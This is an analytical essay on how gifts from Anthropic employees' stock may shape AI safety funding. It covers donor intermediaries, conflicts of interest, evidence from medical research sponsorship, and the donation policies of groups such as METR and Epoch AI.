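The Bay Area has many places where people share this kind of information. The New York Times' *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (2025) describes Lighthaven, a gated complex in a former Berkeley hotel where the Rationalists, a community focused on the risks of AI, regularly meet people from the technology industry. Several safety groups have worked from Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley. People in these circles also often live together.

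Conferences work in a similar way. Transformer counted nearly 30 registrations from Anthropic at the effective altruism conference in San Francisco, while four rivals, including Google DeepMind, together had fewer than half as many. The comparison is slightly unfair to Google DeepMind because many of its staff would have had to fly in from London. Three of the Anthropic registrants were recruiters, who presumably came to hire people, but that leaves about two dozen possible donors, some of whom may control millions of dollars. A charity director living in San Francisco needed only a ticket to meet them, while one from Jakarta would also have needed a long flight and a visa.

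Personal contacts are better at telling a donor whether a group is good than whether it needs money. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, someone who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five groups that could make good use of another $10 million, among them METR and Apollo Research. Another reader pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker declined to discuss specific groups, but said that sometimes a group has just won a very large grant and the news hasn't spread yet. If a well-connected grant evaluator can't tell which groups are short of money, an engineer who hears about groups from friends will often get it wrong too.

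Being near donors doesn't guarantee their support either. MIRI has been in Berkeley for many years, yet Transformer thought it unlikely to get much of the money from Anthropic stock. Transformer thought the same of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, a goal MIRI's leaders share. The donors' financial stake may be part of the reason, but people who agreed with MIRI would mostly not have taken a job at Anthropic. Shared opinions seem to matter at least as much as proximity. Members of a close community tend to share both location and opinions, and Transformer worried that Anthropic money would make one worldview still more prominent among the groups that are supposed to watch the company.

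### Handing the choice to an adviser

One fundraiser who has talked with Anthropic employees reports that most would rather find a fund manager they trust than compare charities one by one. Several organisations offer to choose charities for donors, and Manifund estimated in mid-2026 how many full-time staff each had working on AI safety.

| Organisation | What it offers a donor | Full-time staff on AI safety |
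|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | A custom list of grants, or a place in one of its funds | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | A giving strategy, grant recommendations and its own funds | 13 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | A pooled fund that moves quickly to fill urgent gaps | 1 |
| Manifund | A public list of projects, and grants that independent "regrantors" choose | 1 |

Coefficient Giving's staff advise donors who give at least $250,000 a year. Every quarter or year, they suggest a set of grants that suits each donor's interests. They also help donors assess their own ideas and may refer them to other funds, such as Longview's. In October 2025 the staff were advising more than 20 people on AI safety, and by May 2026 they wrote of "dozens" of funders, some with billions to give.

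Outside donors can also give to Coefficient Giving's separate funds for causes such as AI safety and global health. In AI safety, its staff usually preferred to advise donors individually so that, for instance, a conservative think tank could have visibly conservative donors.

A donor has another reason to give under her own name. If a group has reached its own limit on the share of its income that comes from Good Ventures, each new dollar from an Anthropic employee lets it accept roughly one more from Good Ventures.

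Advisers may not be able to handle all the money employees want to give. Coefficient Giving's staff expect a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. At $30 million each, it would take about 53 grantmakers to give away $1.6 billion a year, the middle estimate of what Anthropic's employees might give to AI safety. One person at Coefficient Giving has guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants, and they already have other money to give away.

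### Why many donors can end up with one opinion

In the same article that asked for more donors, Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that the organization held a concentrated share of the field's funding and that others could "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, they said that technical safety research became more valuable as AI models improved, but that they were slow to act on this. They were glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had been paying for some of that work in the meantime.

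New donors correct these blind spots only if they make some of their own decisions. If ten Anthropic employees donate to a research group but all follow Coefficient Giving's advice, the group still depends on one organisation's opinion of it. The group may look much less dependent than before, but if that opinion changes, the group could lose all ten donors along with the original grant.

Coefficient Giving's future influence depends a good deal on what the new donors do. If employees added $1.6 billion a year to the funding forecast for 2026, its share of the total would fall from about 54% to 29%. But if the employees let Coefficient Giving's staff direct half of the new money, those staff would influence about 52% of the total, almost as much as now. According to Pollard, Alexander Berger said in July 2026 that he didn't expect Coefficient Giving to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role".

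Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for spreading funding decisions across different organisations. Lewars recalls strategy meetings at which people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" before settling on a plan. A charity in that position may drop a good idea before any funder has seen it. Lewars also argues that people who think independently at different organisations will catch more of each other's errors than the same people in one office.

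Two advisers together miss fewer good projects when their judgments are independent. Suppose each overlooks one good project in five. If their reasons are unrelated, both will overlook only one in 25, but if they have the same friends and the same theory of what makes AI dangerous, they could both overlook the same one in five.

Independent funding also carries a risk, though, which Lewars takes seriously. Some AI safety projects could do harm, for example by publishing dangerous research, and a single overoptimistic funder is enough to get such a project funded. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If each funder has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful project, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one approves it is 10% with one funder, 41% with five and 79% with fifteen. Lewars expects fewer than fifteen sizeable new funders and thinks a group that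 small could share their assessments. They probably could, but they would then decide less independently and be more likely to overlook the same projects.

New funders might also hire the same sort of people. When a Coefficient Giving grantmaker named four colleagues who had joined early in their careers, a reader noticed that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Lewars suggests recruiting from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs, which seems more useful for global health than for AI safety. Lewars runs an advisory firm and a small fund that would gain if donors took this advice, and tells readers to discount the argument for that reason.

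Manifund's regrantors are an easier way for donors to add some variety to what they fund. Regrantors make their own decisions in public and can send money within days. The FTX Future Fund ran a larger regranting scheme before FTX collapsed. Some think it was a great improvement because it let many more people make unusual bets, while others think it wasted a lot of money.

### How charities approach AI company staff

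Charities without friends at Anthropic have to find other ways to get its employees' attention. In one WhatsApp group, someone asked for donation ideas to pass on to Anthropic employees. Members quickly overwhelmed that person with their own charities, funds and pet projects, many of which clearly didn't fit the request.

A donor adviser in the group, who admits to having joined in, later urged charities to stop sending cold emails. Employees of AI companies had told the adviser that they were each getting up to 20 a week from charities and wealth managers. They believed that senders were scraping their addresses from the web or guessing them from the format of company email addresses.

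Emailing a donor costs a charity almost nothing and might bring in a million dollars, so every charity has a reason to do it. But if 200 groups each wrote to every donor once a quarter, each donor would get about 15 pitches a week, and no group would stand out more than before. The groups would also have to pay people to write all those emails.

Some fundraisers hide what they want. They ask for advice when they want money, or present a project meant to reduce the suffering of chickens as climate work because the donor cares about the climate. After this happens a few times, a donor may start to wonder which of the people she likes at a party will ask her for money next week. If she stops going to such events, charities lose the kind of contact that brings money to new projects.

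The adviser told charities to earn good ratings from evaluators the staff already trust, such as GiveWell, Coefficient Giving or Longview, and to have a budgeted plan for growth. This is sensible advice for charities those evaluators are likely to look at. One fundraiser objected that it amounts to telling all other charities to wait for the existing gatekeepers, and said that careful cold approaches had worked for her. She also pointed out that the adviser ran an advisory business while recommending intermediaries, which the adviser conceded was convenient. Nobody in the argument had figures on how often cold emails succeed. Both may be right, since thoughtful messages to well-chosen donors can work as long as few people send them.

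A shared application would ease the problem, because a charity could apply once instead of writing to every donor. In 2026 Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs Lighthaven, announced one called Lightcone Commons. It is due to run four rounds a year with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others, and Manifund expected it to give out $20 million in 2026. Groups can apply without knowing anyone in Berkeley, although the people who run the process are part of the Berkeley community.

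### Faster grants nearby, fewer far away

There is decent evidence that formal grantmaking is too slow and that donors who already know a project can help. Coefficient Giving's staff say that when they hire one grantmaker too few, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A former grantmaker there recalls proposals that seemed worth funding but were delayed too long or rejected because nobody had time to study them. An engineer who has worked with the applicant can skip most of that study, and in AI safety she may know the subject better than a professional grantmaker. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's staff spent their money on improving their own industry, because they are experts in it.

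The shortage of grantmakers has also made it harder for people they don't know to get funding. Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls for AI safety proposals so that its staff could spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting founders to fill them. The staff say this has worked well, but they can only recruit founders they can find, which probably favours people who are already well connected.

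About 7% of respondents to the 2024 survey lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. One essayist describes people in cities such as Lagos and Nairobi who draft rules for AI and teach the public about it without a salary or institutional support. According to the essay, they can't get funding because grantmakers look for credentials they recognise. The essay doesn't name these people or assess their work, so it is hard to know how many good projects go unfunded. A donor in San Francisco would also find it hard to judge these projects, and a regrantor living in Nairobi could help her.

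In Europe, money from California can be a drawback in itself. Coefficient Giving's staff say that a group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European funders. Google DeepMind's employees in London are better placed to fill that role than anyone at Anthropic's headquarters.

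## Whether a stake in AI companies biases what donors fund

An Anthropic employee who gives to AI safety usually keeps shares that would lose value if governments stopped companies from building more powerful models. Critics call this a conflict of interest and expect it to affect which groups get money and what those groups are willing to say, though either effect could occur without the other.

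- **Donor bias:** people with AI shares favour work that doesn't threaten their employer.
- **Softened criticism:** groups that depend on these donors say less against AI companies in order to keep the money.
- **Lost trust:** the public stops believing groups that live on gifts from people with AI shares, even if the groups are honest.

### How much different donors stand to lose

The conflict of interest is much smaller for a typical Google engineer than for someone whose wealth is mostly Anthropic stock. Suppose a strict law halved the value of every AI business. The figures below are invented but plausible.

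| | Google engineer | Anthropic engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Total savings | $1.5 million | $4.5 million |
| Employer's shares within those savings | $500,000 | $4 million |
| Part of the employer's value that comes from AI | 20% | 100% |
| Loss if AI businesses lose half their value | $50,000 | $2 million |
| Loss as a share of savings | 3% | 44% |

Shares aren't the whole of anyone's stake. A Google DeepMind researcher with the same savings as the Google engineer might lose her job too.

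Selfish calculation is a poor explanation of bias even for the Anthropic engineer. Suppose the strict law would reduce the value of her shares by $2 million, and a $100,000 gift to a group campaigning for it would raise its chance of passing by one in 10,000. Her expected loss on the shares would be $200, which is unlikely to deter someone willing to give $100,000.

If a donor's shares in an AI company influence her giving, they probably do so by changing what she believes. Someone whose house, friends and career depend on Anthropic may find the arguments for a pause in AI development less convincing than she otherwise would, even if she never thinks about the share price. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. This bias doesn't depend on how likely her gift is to change anything, and it could push thousands of donors in the same direction.

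Hiring could produce the same pattern even if owning shares didn't bias donors. Few opponents of frontier models apply to Anthropic, so its staff would give little to pause campaigns even if the company paid them only in cash.

### What critics predict

In March 2026, Transformer predicted that Anthropic money would most benefit groups whose work makes the company look responsible: evaluators whose tests feed into its safety policy, alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems act as people intend) and people who write moderate rules. It expected the critical groups PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable to gain little.

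It also predicted little funding for groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute. That part of the prediction fits a donor who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it anyway. A donor who cared only about the share price would pay for lobbying against AI laws.

According to one critic, Anthropic money might spread three beliefs: that researchers can solve alignment within a few years if they have enough money and talent, that building more capable models helps them do it, and that technical research reduces the danger more than protest or regulation does. Much of the disagreement about bias is about whether these beliefs are true. If they are, giving mostly to research and evaluation is sensible, whatever the donors' motives. Otherwise, the donations could leave the most useful work underfunded and lead the public to believe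 that experts have the problem under control.

### What the records show

Few public records show what Anthropic's staff have given to AI safety charities, partly because donor-advised funds don't have to name their donors.

Political gifts are easier to trace because US campaigns have to report the employers of their larger donors. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener are the candidates who have received the most from Anthropic employees, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Both wrote state AI laws that Anthropic has to obey, which seems to count against donor bias. But Public First, the advocacy group that Anthropic funds, also supports both candidates, so these gifts don't show whether staff would fund something their employer opposes.

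OpenAI employees have at least argued with their employer about politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main political opponent of Public First. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees complained about the company's links to the group and pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs about them at a tense meeting in May 2026. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the group soon afterwards. Complaining takes less commitment than making a large donation to the other side, but these employees didn't accept their company's politics just because they owned its stock.

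The most detailed record of giving by anyone with a large stake in Anthropic is that of Jaan Tallinn, an investor. He led the company's first big funding round, worth $124 million, although he told Semafor he feared that another AI company would speed up the race. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and some of his gifts contradict the predicted pattern. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.607 million for MIRI, the third-largest recommendation and nearly three times METR's $548,000. It also lists $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which tracks how AI companies handle safety. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied for binding federal rules, and $31,000 for The Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies' broken promises.

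These figures are weaker evidence of Tallinn's own preferences than they seem. Twelve evaluators recommended the grants in 2025, and Tallinn decided how far to rely on each and made some final adjustments. One commentator says Tallinn delegates so much of the decision because of his conflict of interest. Two of the evaluators lead MIRI, but their track recommended only $46,000 for it, and nearly all the rest of MIRI's money came from a separate track. Most of MIRI's money was a matching pledge, payable only if other donors gave.

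PauseAI is on neither list, but the lists omit some grants, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has named the fund among her group's supporters.

### Holly Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving

Elmore has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund PauseAI US "because they serve Anthropic's interests", as Transformer reported. She says the dispute began in 2023, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. She also says its staff gave her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause as a policy.

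Open Philanthropy has ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky has worked at both, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn had wanted Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, to join Anthropic's board.

Lack of money is unlikely to explain the refusal today. PauseAI US has three staff, and Elmore put its yearly budget at about $440,000. Coefficient Giving gave around a thousand times that amount to AI safety in 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, described in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is more than 360 times PauseAI US's yearly budget.

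Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have answered Elmore directly, and the nearest thing to a reply predates her post. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024), said that the funder turned down the vast majority of proposals for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about those reasons were wrong. He thought the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and that the groups his team supported criticised them too rarely. He also acknowledged that some groups might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's past or present connections to AI companies.

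Oliver Habryka, whose organisation runs Lighthaven, disagreed with much of this. He thought most complaints about the funder accurately described what Good Ventures was willing to fund, since he estimated that it supplied about 95% of the money. Muehlhauser denied that figure, particularly for his own team. Habryka also guessed that a group could lose its funding for criticising Moskovitz in public. He had his own grievance, because Good Ventures had stopped supporting the community his organisation serves.

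Elmore's explanation is possible but unproven. Good Ventures has also avoided some conservative policy groups, which suggests that it is generally cautious about its reputation and could have avoided a protest movement for the same reason. Its advisers may also doubt that protests work. A reader of Elmore's post pointed out that a funder might refuse a proposal for anything from strong hostility to a narrow preference for other proposals.

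Elmore thinks her group may be healthier without Coefficient Giving because it has many other supporters. Manifund's *PauseAI US* page lists several donations, including one of $90,000. It doesn't list donors' employers, so it can't show whether any donors work at AI companies.

### Whether groups soften their criticism

Suppose the director of a small research group expects $2 million next year from ten Anthropic employees, and one of her researchers drafts a report that calls the company reckless. Even if nobody threatens her, she may ask for a milder title, delay the report or give the researcher another topic, and outsiders will never see the harsher version.

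The philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and TNW calls independent scrutiny "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Anthropic's safety policy, revised in February 2026, calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, which suggests it recognises part of the problem. A group funded by employees' stock would own no Anthropic shares once the donors' funds had sold them, but its income the next year could still depend on the share price.

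The available evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's grantees, and it is mixed. When people doubted that these grantees criticised AI companies, one of Muehlhauser's colleagues collected about 30 examples of public criticism by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. At least two of the writers worked for a publication that Open Philanthropy had never funded. The other examples show that a group could criticise AI companies and still get grants, but not how much criticism went unwritten.

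One critic thought that attacking OpenAI had become safe because Open Philanthropy's relations with it had already broken down. Comparing how groups treat OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore be a better test of whether money from Anthropic's staff makes them cautious. If it does, they should criticise OpenAI but go easy on Anthropic, whereas groups that dislike public fights should treat both companies alike.

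Any test of this bias has to account for evaluators' need for access to unreleased models, which a company can withdraw. A group that accepts no gifts from AI company staff might still choose its words carefully to keep that access.

### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how company money affects research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017) examined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies with different sponsors. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

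Poor methods didn't explain the gap. The sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors unaware of who gets which treatment. Sponsors may have affected the results in other ways, such as by comparing a new drug with a weak rival or leaving bad results unpublished. An AI evaluator could similarly run every test honestly but spend its time on the dangers that companies are already happy to discuss.

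The 27% figure doesn't apply to employees' gifts. A drug company often designs the study, controls the data and profits from the result. An Anthropic engineer who gives to a research group usually doesn't design its studies or control its data, and she is one donor among many. Anthropic's equity match makes the distinction less clear, since most of an early employee's gift can come from the company, though the employee still chooses who gets it.

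A closer comparison is a study of researchers' personal ties to drug companies. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017), Rosa Ahn and colleagues looked at 195 drug trials. Their figures imply that 78% of trials whose lead researchers had such ties produced positive results, compared with 52% of the others. The difference remained after they allowed for who had funded the trial.

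This is decent evidence that personal financial ties are associated with more favorable findings. It is weaker evidence about shares, because only about one in ten of the lead researchers owned stock, and companies may seek out researchers who are already working on promising drugs. It also concerns the people who do the research, so it applies more closely to an AI safety group whose own staff hold Anthropic shares than to one that accepts a gift from an Anthropic employee.

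### The case for accepting the money

People who build AI models know a lot about how those models fail. An engineer who has watched her company rush a safety test can probably tell a serious evaluator from a weak one. Her knowledge is less useful for deciding whether Congress should pause AI development, because that decision depends on politics, foreign relations and how much risk the public will accept. Kat Rosqueta, who directs a philanthropy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who work hard in one part of the technology industry have had little time to understand wider problems.

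Defenders also point out that many employees joined Anthropic because they feared AI. Early staff held that view when their shares were worth very little, which is a good answer to the charge that wealth shaped it. But they also believed from the start that a careful company should build frontier models. They could be sincere about this and still be biased, since years of rising share prices would hardly encourage them to reconsider.

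A completed gift brings the donor no profit, but the donor may still own a lot more stock. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2025 can get the full match and keep three times as much stock as she gave. The co-founders would still have stock worth about $28 billion at the IPO price after giving away 80% of theirs.

Even a selfless donor has a reason to protect the share price until her donor-advised fund sells the shares she gave. A lower price would shrink both her gift and the matching donation, so if she wants more money for malaria nets, she might hesitate to fund a campaign to pause AI development. Cash already in the fund is therefore somewhat less compromised than pledged shares.

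Some people with AI wealth fund critics, as Tallinn's grants show. Public records may undercount employees who do the same. PauseAI's British branch says that much of the money available to it comes only on condition of anonymity, and that fear of retaliation by an AI company is one legitimate reason for a donor to stay unnamed. It is therefore plausible that some employees give anonymously, but this doesn't show how common such gifts are.

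The strongest practical argument for accepting the money is that refusing it could leave the work undone. If a group turns down $1 million from Anthropic's staff and other donors replace only $400,000, it has $600,000 less for research. Refusing may also make it more dependent on Coefficient Giving, whose main donor invested in Anthropic himself. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on what the group does. An evaluator mainly offers a judgement that others can trust, and METR has managed without gifts from staff of the leading AI companies. A group that publishes mathematical proofs loses less by accepting, because other researchers can check a proof without knowing who paid for it.

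The rules for matching and donor-advised funds also favour research over campaigning, whatever donors prefer. PauseAI's British branch, for example, does political work and so isn't a registered charity. Even if pause campaigns get little money from Anthropic employees, that alone wouldn't show that owning shares biases what they fund, because these rules could also explain it.

### Trust, and what Jacob Coxon gave up

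People may distrust a group because of its donors even if their money has not changed its work. A commenter quoted by Transformer warned that critics could easily portray groups with such donors as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

An experiment on doctors suggests that this danger is real. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of trials of invented drugs, and randomly varied what each summary said about funding. The odds that doctors were willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the US government had. Company funding reduced the credibility of well-designed trials as well as poor ones. The doctors were reacting to company sponsorship, so news of an employee's personal gift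 might harm credibility less.

Owning shares also affects how people judge individual critics. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. He told Axios' *Scoop* that staff had to stay six months before any of their stock vested, so he left with none. In his resignation post, which drew more than 115 million views, he said such fears were not a marketing stunt. He said that without Anthropic shares, he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

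Owning shares in an AI company can make an employee's statements about AI more or less believable, depending on whether they would lower or raise the share price. People often suspect that shareholders who warn that AI could end humanity are advertising, because a machine that powerful also sounds like a very valuable product. But an employee with $4 million of Anthropic stock who calls for a law that would halve its value is arguing against her own interest.

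Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. A scandal at Anthropic might help OpenAI, while strict industry-wide rules would hurt it. But he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety and was worried about what competition would make it do later. Someone trying to help OpenAI would probably have criticized Anthropic more harshly.

Coxon's departure is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Nobody has published what his shares would have been worth. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and presumably left with vested stock. They could gain some of the same credibility by selling their shares and disclosing the sale. Coxon, by contrast, has no Anthropic stock to donate to groups working on the danger he describes.

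### The data that would settle the question

In a 2026 forum essay, one writer predicted that, if the critics are right, Anthropic stock will supply more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits over the next five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The writer would admit to being wrong if most funding came from outside the industry and groups produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. However, slow growth could also mean that a group was badly run or that its donors couldn't get a tax deduction.

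More direct tests would need different data for each claim.

| Claim | Data needed | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Donor bias | Employees' grants before and after they sell most of their employer's shares | They give more to critics after selling |
| Softened criticism | Groups' statements about each AI company before and after they receive gifts from its staff | They criticise the donors' employer less but its rivals as much as before |
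| Lost trust | A survey that shows readers the same report with different funding notes | Readers believe it less when AI company staff paid for it |

When Anthropic's lock-up ends in spring 2027, researchers will have a chance to test whether owning the company's stock biases donors. Some employees will sell most of their stock within weeks and others will keep it. The two groups will differ in other ways, since people who fear a crash or dislike the company may sell sooner. It would therefore help to compare each donor's giving with their own earlier gifts. Researchers would also need to know which organizations had asked for money and been refused. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether donors had rejected campaigns to pause AI development or had never heard from them.

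Donor-advised fund providers could publish totals for each employer and type of recipient without naming anyone. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* similarly argues that disclosure by political groups lets the public check who is trying to influence elections. For many of its 2026 grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund already names both Tallinn and Moskovitz and gives two amounts, which should let outsiders compare how two early Anthropic investors treat the same applicants.

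The survey on trust would be the cheapest test and wouldn't require donors to cooperate. A polling company could show a few thousand people one evaluator's report on an Anthropic model, tell some of them that Anthropic employees had helped pay for it, and get the results before most of the pledged shares can be sold.

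## Rules that recipients set for money from AI company staff

Groups that expect offers of Anthropic money must decide what to accept long before anyone can measure whether the money biases them. A few have published rules, which differ widely. METR refuses donations from all employees of leading AI companies, while Epoch AI does paid work for the companies themselves.

### What the published policies allow

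| Group | Money from AI companies | Personal gifts from their staff | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses free access to models | Refuses them | Many of its supporters, and any unresolved conflict of interest in its reports on companies |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it | Refuses them at present | Funders with a link to a story, in its publication Transformer |
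| Epoch AI | Accepts it | Not stated | Gifts of $70,000 or more, and most paid work worth $30,000 or more |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Not reported | No published policy in March 2026 | Not reported |

METR used to be open to gifts from AI company employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half of its funding, according to its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that in practice it had been stricter than this. By early December, two weeks after Anthropic's IPO, METR's donation page ruled out gifts made by any employee of a frontier AI company or at an employee's direction. Including directed gifts matters because an employee who recommends a grant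 from a donor-advised fund isn't legally the donor. METR may have made the change before the IPO.

The entries for Tarbell and the last three groups come from Transformer's March article, so their rules may have changed since. Tarbell, which pays for journalists to cover AI, publishes Transformer and so has a direct stake in how readers see this question.

Epoch AI lists contracts with Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Before accepting a contract, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over what it publishes, and it tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that donors don't subsidise its clients. This policy is reasonable for a group that mostly publishes data other people can check, but it barely covers donations from individual employees. If 20 Anthropic engineers each gave Epoch $60,000, the $1.2 million would not appear on its list of donors.

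PauseAI's British branch asks donors who want to stay anonymous whether they have major financial interests in AI, not counting broad holdings such as index funds. It would usually still accept a gift from a donor who does. It mainly worries that a donor's holdings might give them a reason to steer the campaign, for instance towards attacking Anthropic and leaving OpenAI alone. If a donor tried to do this, it would return the money.

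### Reviewers of AI companies

Rules on accepting money from AI company staff matter most for groups that judge whether an AI company's safety claims are true. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company to review its risk reports, but requires this only once models reach a very high level of capability.

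Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gave his own reasons for the delay the same day in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that a reviewer sees confidential material and then gives a public verdict on it. If the verdict is unreasonable, Anthropic can hardly rebut it without revealing that material. He therefore wants reviewers with no real or apparent conflict of interest, which is a stricter test than owning no Anthropic shares.

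Karnofsky thinks this test could be hard to pass, because many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and may donate to possible reviewers. He doubts that government agencies would want to comment publicly on particular companies. Anthropic also had almost no experience of outside review, beyond a pilot that covered part of one of its four risk categories. Karnofsky argues that a promise to start later would push the company to practise now and let possible reviewers know that work was coming. He also concedes that the threshold should ideally be lower, and that the team set it where it did partly because time had run out.

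Anthropic's written rule doesn't solve the problem of reviewers that depend on gifts from its staff. Such a reviewer could own no stock in the company and so meet a narrow reading of "no financial interest", but it would still fail Karnofsky's test.

The argument is a weaker reason for delay than it was in February. METR's *Updates* list a May review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, and October and November reviews of two sections of the August report. So at least one group did the work without taking employees' money. But METR has other ties to the company that a ban on donations doesn't remove. Karnofsky writes that he worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, and METR now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under such a policy.

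Illinois will soon make reviewers' independence a matter of law as well as company policy. From January 2028, the state will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, one of the law's supporters, began work in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. It argues that auditors need deep access to information that companies don't publish.

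If developers pay for these audits, as companies pay their accountants, an auditor that refuses gifts from staff will still have a larger conflict of interest, because an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client.

### Refusing the money

A group that refuses employees' gifts can't come to depend on them, and it can explain its policy in one sentence. METR's experience suggests that a well-known group can do without such gifts. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, equal to an eighth of what the whole field received in 2025. A new group with no reputation would probably find that much harder. Even METR needs a lot of money because, as Barnes explains, it has to compete with AI companies for researchers.

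Deciding whose money to refuse is difficult. METR's wording appears to exclude a Google engineer who works on maps and has little of her savings in AI, but not someone who left Anthropic last month with $4 million of its stock. It also doesn't exclude investors. METR thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for its recommendations, and the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, is an early investor in Anthropic.

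The rules are also hard to enforce for small gifts. METR directs most donors to the website every.org, which passes their money on in batches, so METR probably relies on AI company staff to read the notice and exclude themselves.

Tarbell refuses one kind of donor but has still faced a complaint about another. OpenAI complained to NBC News about a story because Tarbell had paid the story's author through a fellowship. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) relays OpenAI's point that Tarbell got some of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI and featured in the story. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that the fellows have complete editorial independence and answer to editors at the publications where they work. Although that arrangement didn't prevent the complaint, it probably protects the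 journalism better than the donation policy does.

### Capping its share of the budget

A cap lets a group accept some money from AI company staff without depending on it too heavily. If a research group with a $5 million budget limits this money to 20% of its income, it can accept $1 for every $4 it raises elsewhere, or $1 million if other donors give $4 million.

| | Other donors give | Staff money allowed | Total |
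|---|---|---|---|
| This year | $4 million | $1 million | $5 million |
| Another funder withdraws $1 million | $3 million | $750,000 | $3.75 million |
| Another funder adds $1 million | $5 million | $1.25 million | $6.25 million |

If Anthropic employees offered $3 million, the group would have to turn away $2 million, enough to pay ten researchers at $200,000 each. It could accept the full offer only by raising $12 million from other people.

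The second row shows a less obvious drawback of the cap. When another funder withdraws $1 million, the group also has to give up $250,000 of staff money, just when it most needs it. The cap makes the group less dependent on Anthropic's employees but more dependent on all its other funders, including Coefficient Giving. Averaging income over three years would reduce this effect.

A cap on gifts from Anthropic employees should also count the company's equity match. Suppose a group limits employees' own gifts to 20% of its income but treats the match as ordinary income, and all its staff gifts come from early employees with the three-for-one match. With $4 million from other donors, it could take $4 million from employees and $12 million from Anthropic. Employees' own gifts would be exactly 20% of its $20 million income, but 80% would have come from the employees and the company together.

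Even a well-written cap leaves a group under some pressure from donors, because losing $1 million could mean dismissing five researchers. The group could reduce that pressure by spending donations from AI company staff on things it can stop buying, such as computing power, and paying salaries from other income. To apply the cap, it would also need to know where its donors work, which it often can't tell when a grant comes from a donor-advised fund.

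### Telling readers who paid

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves. It works best next to the claim it concerns. METR promises to put unresolved conflicts in the report on the company, where readers will see them. A list of donors on a separate page mainly helps journalists and critics who go looking for it.

Disclosure is easy to get wrong, even for careful people. Transformer's March article about Anthropic's donors disclosed several of its publisher's funders, but later had to add Longview Philanthropy, which stood to gain from the giving the article described.

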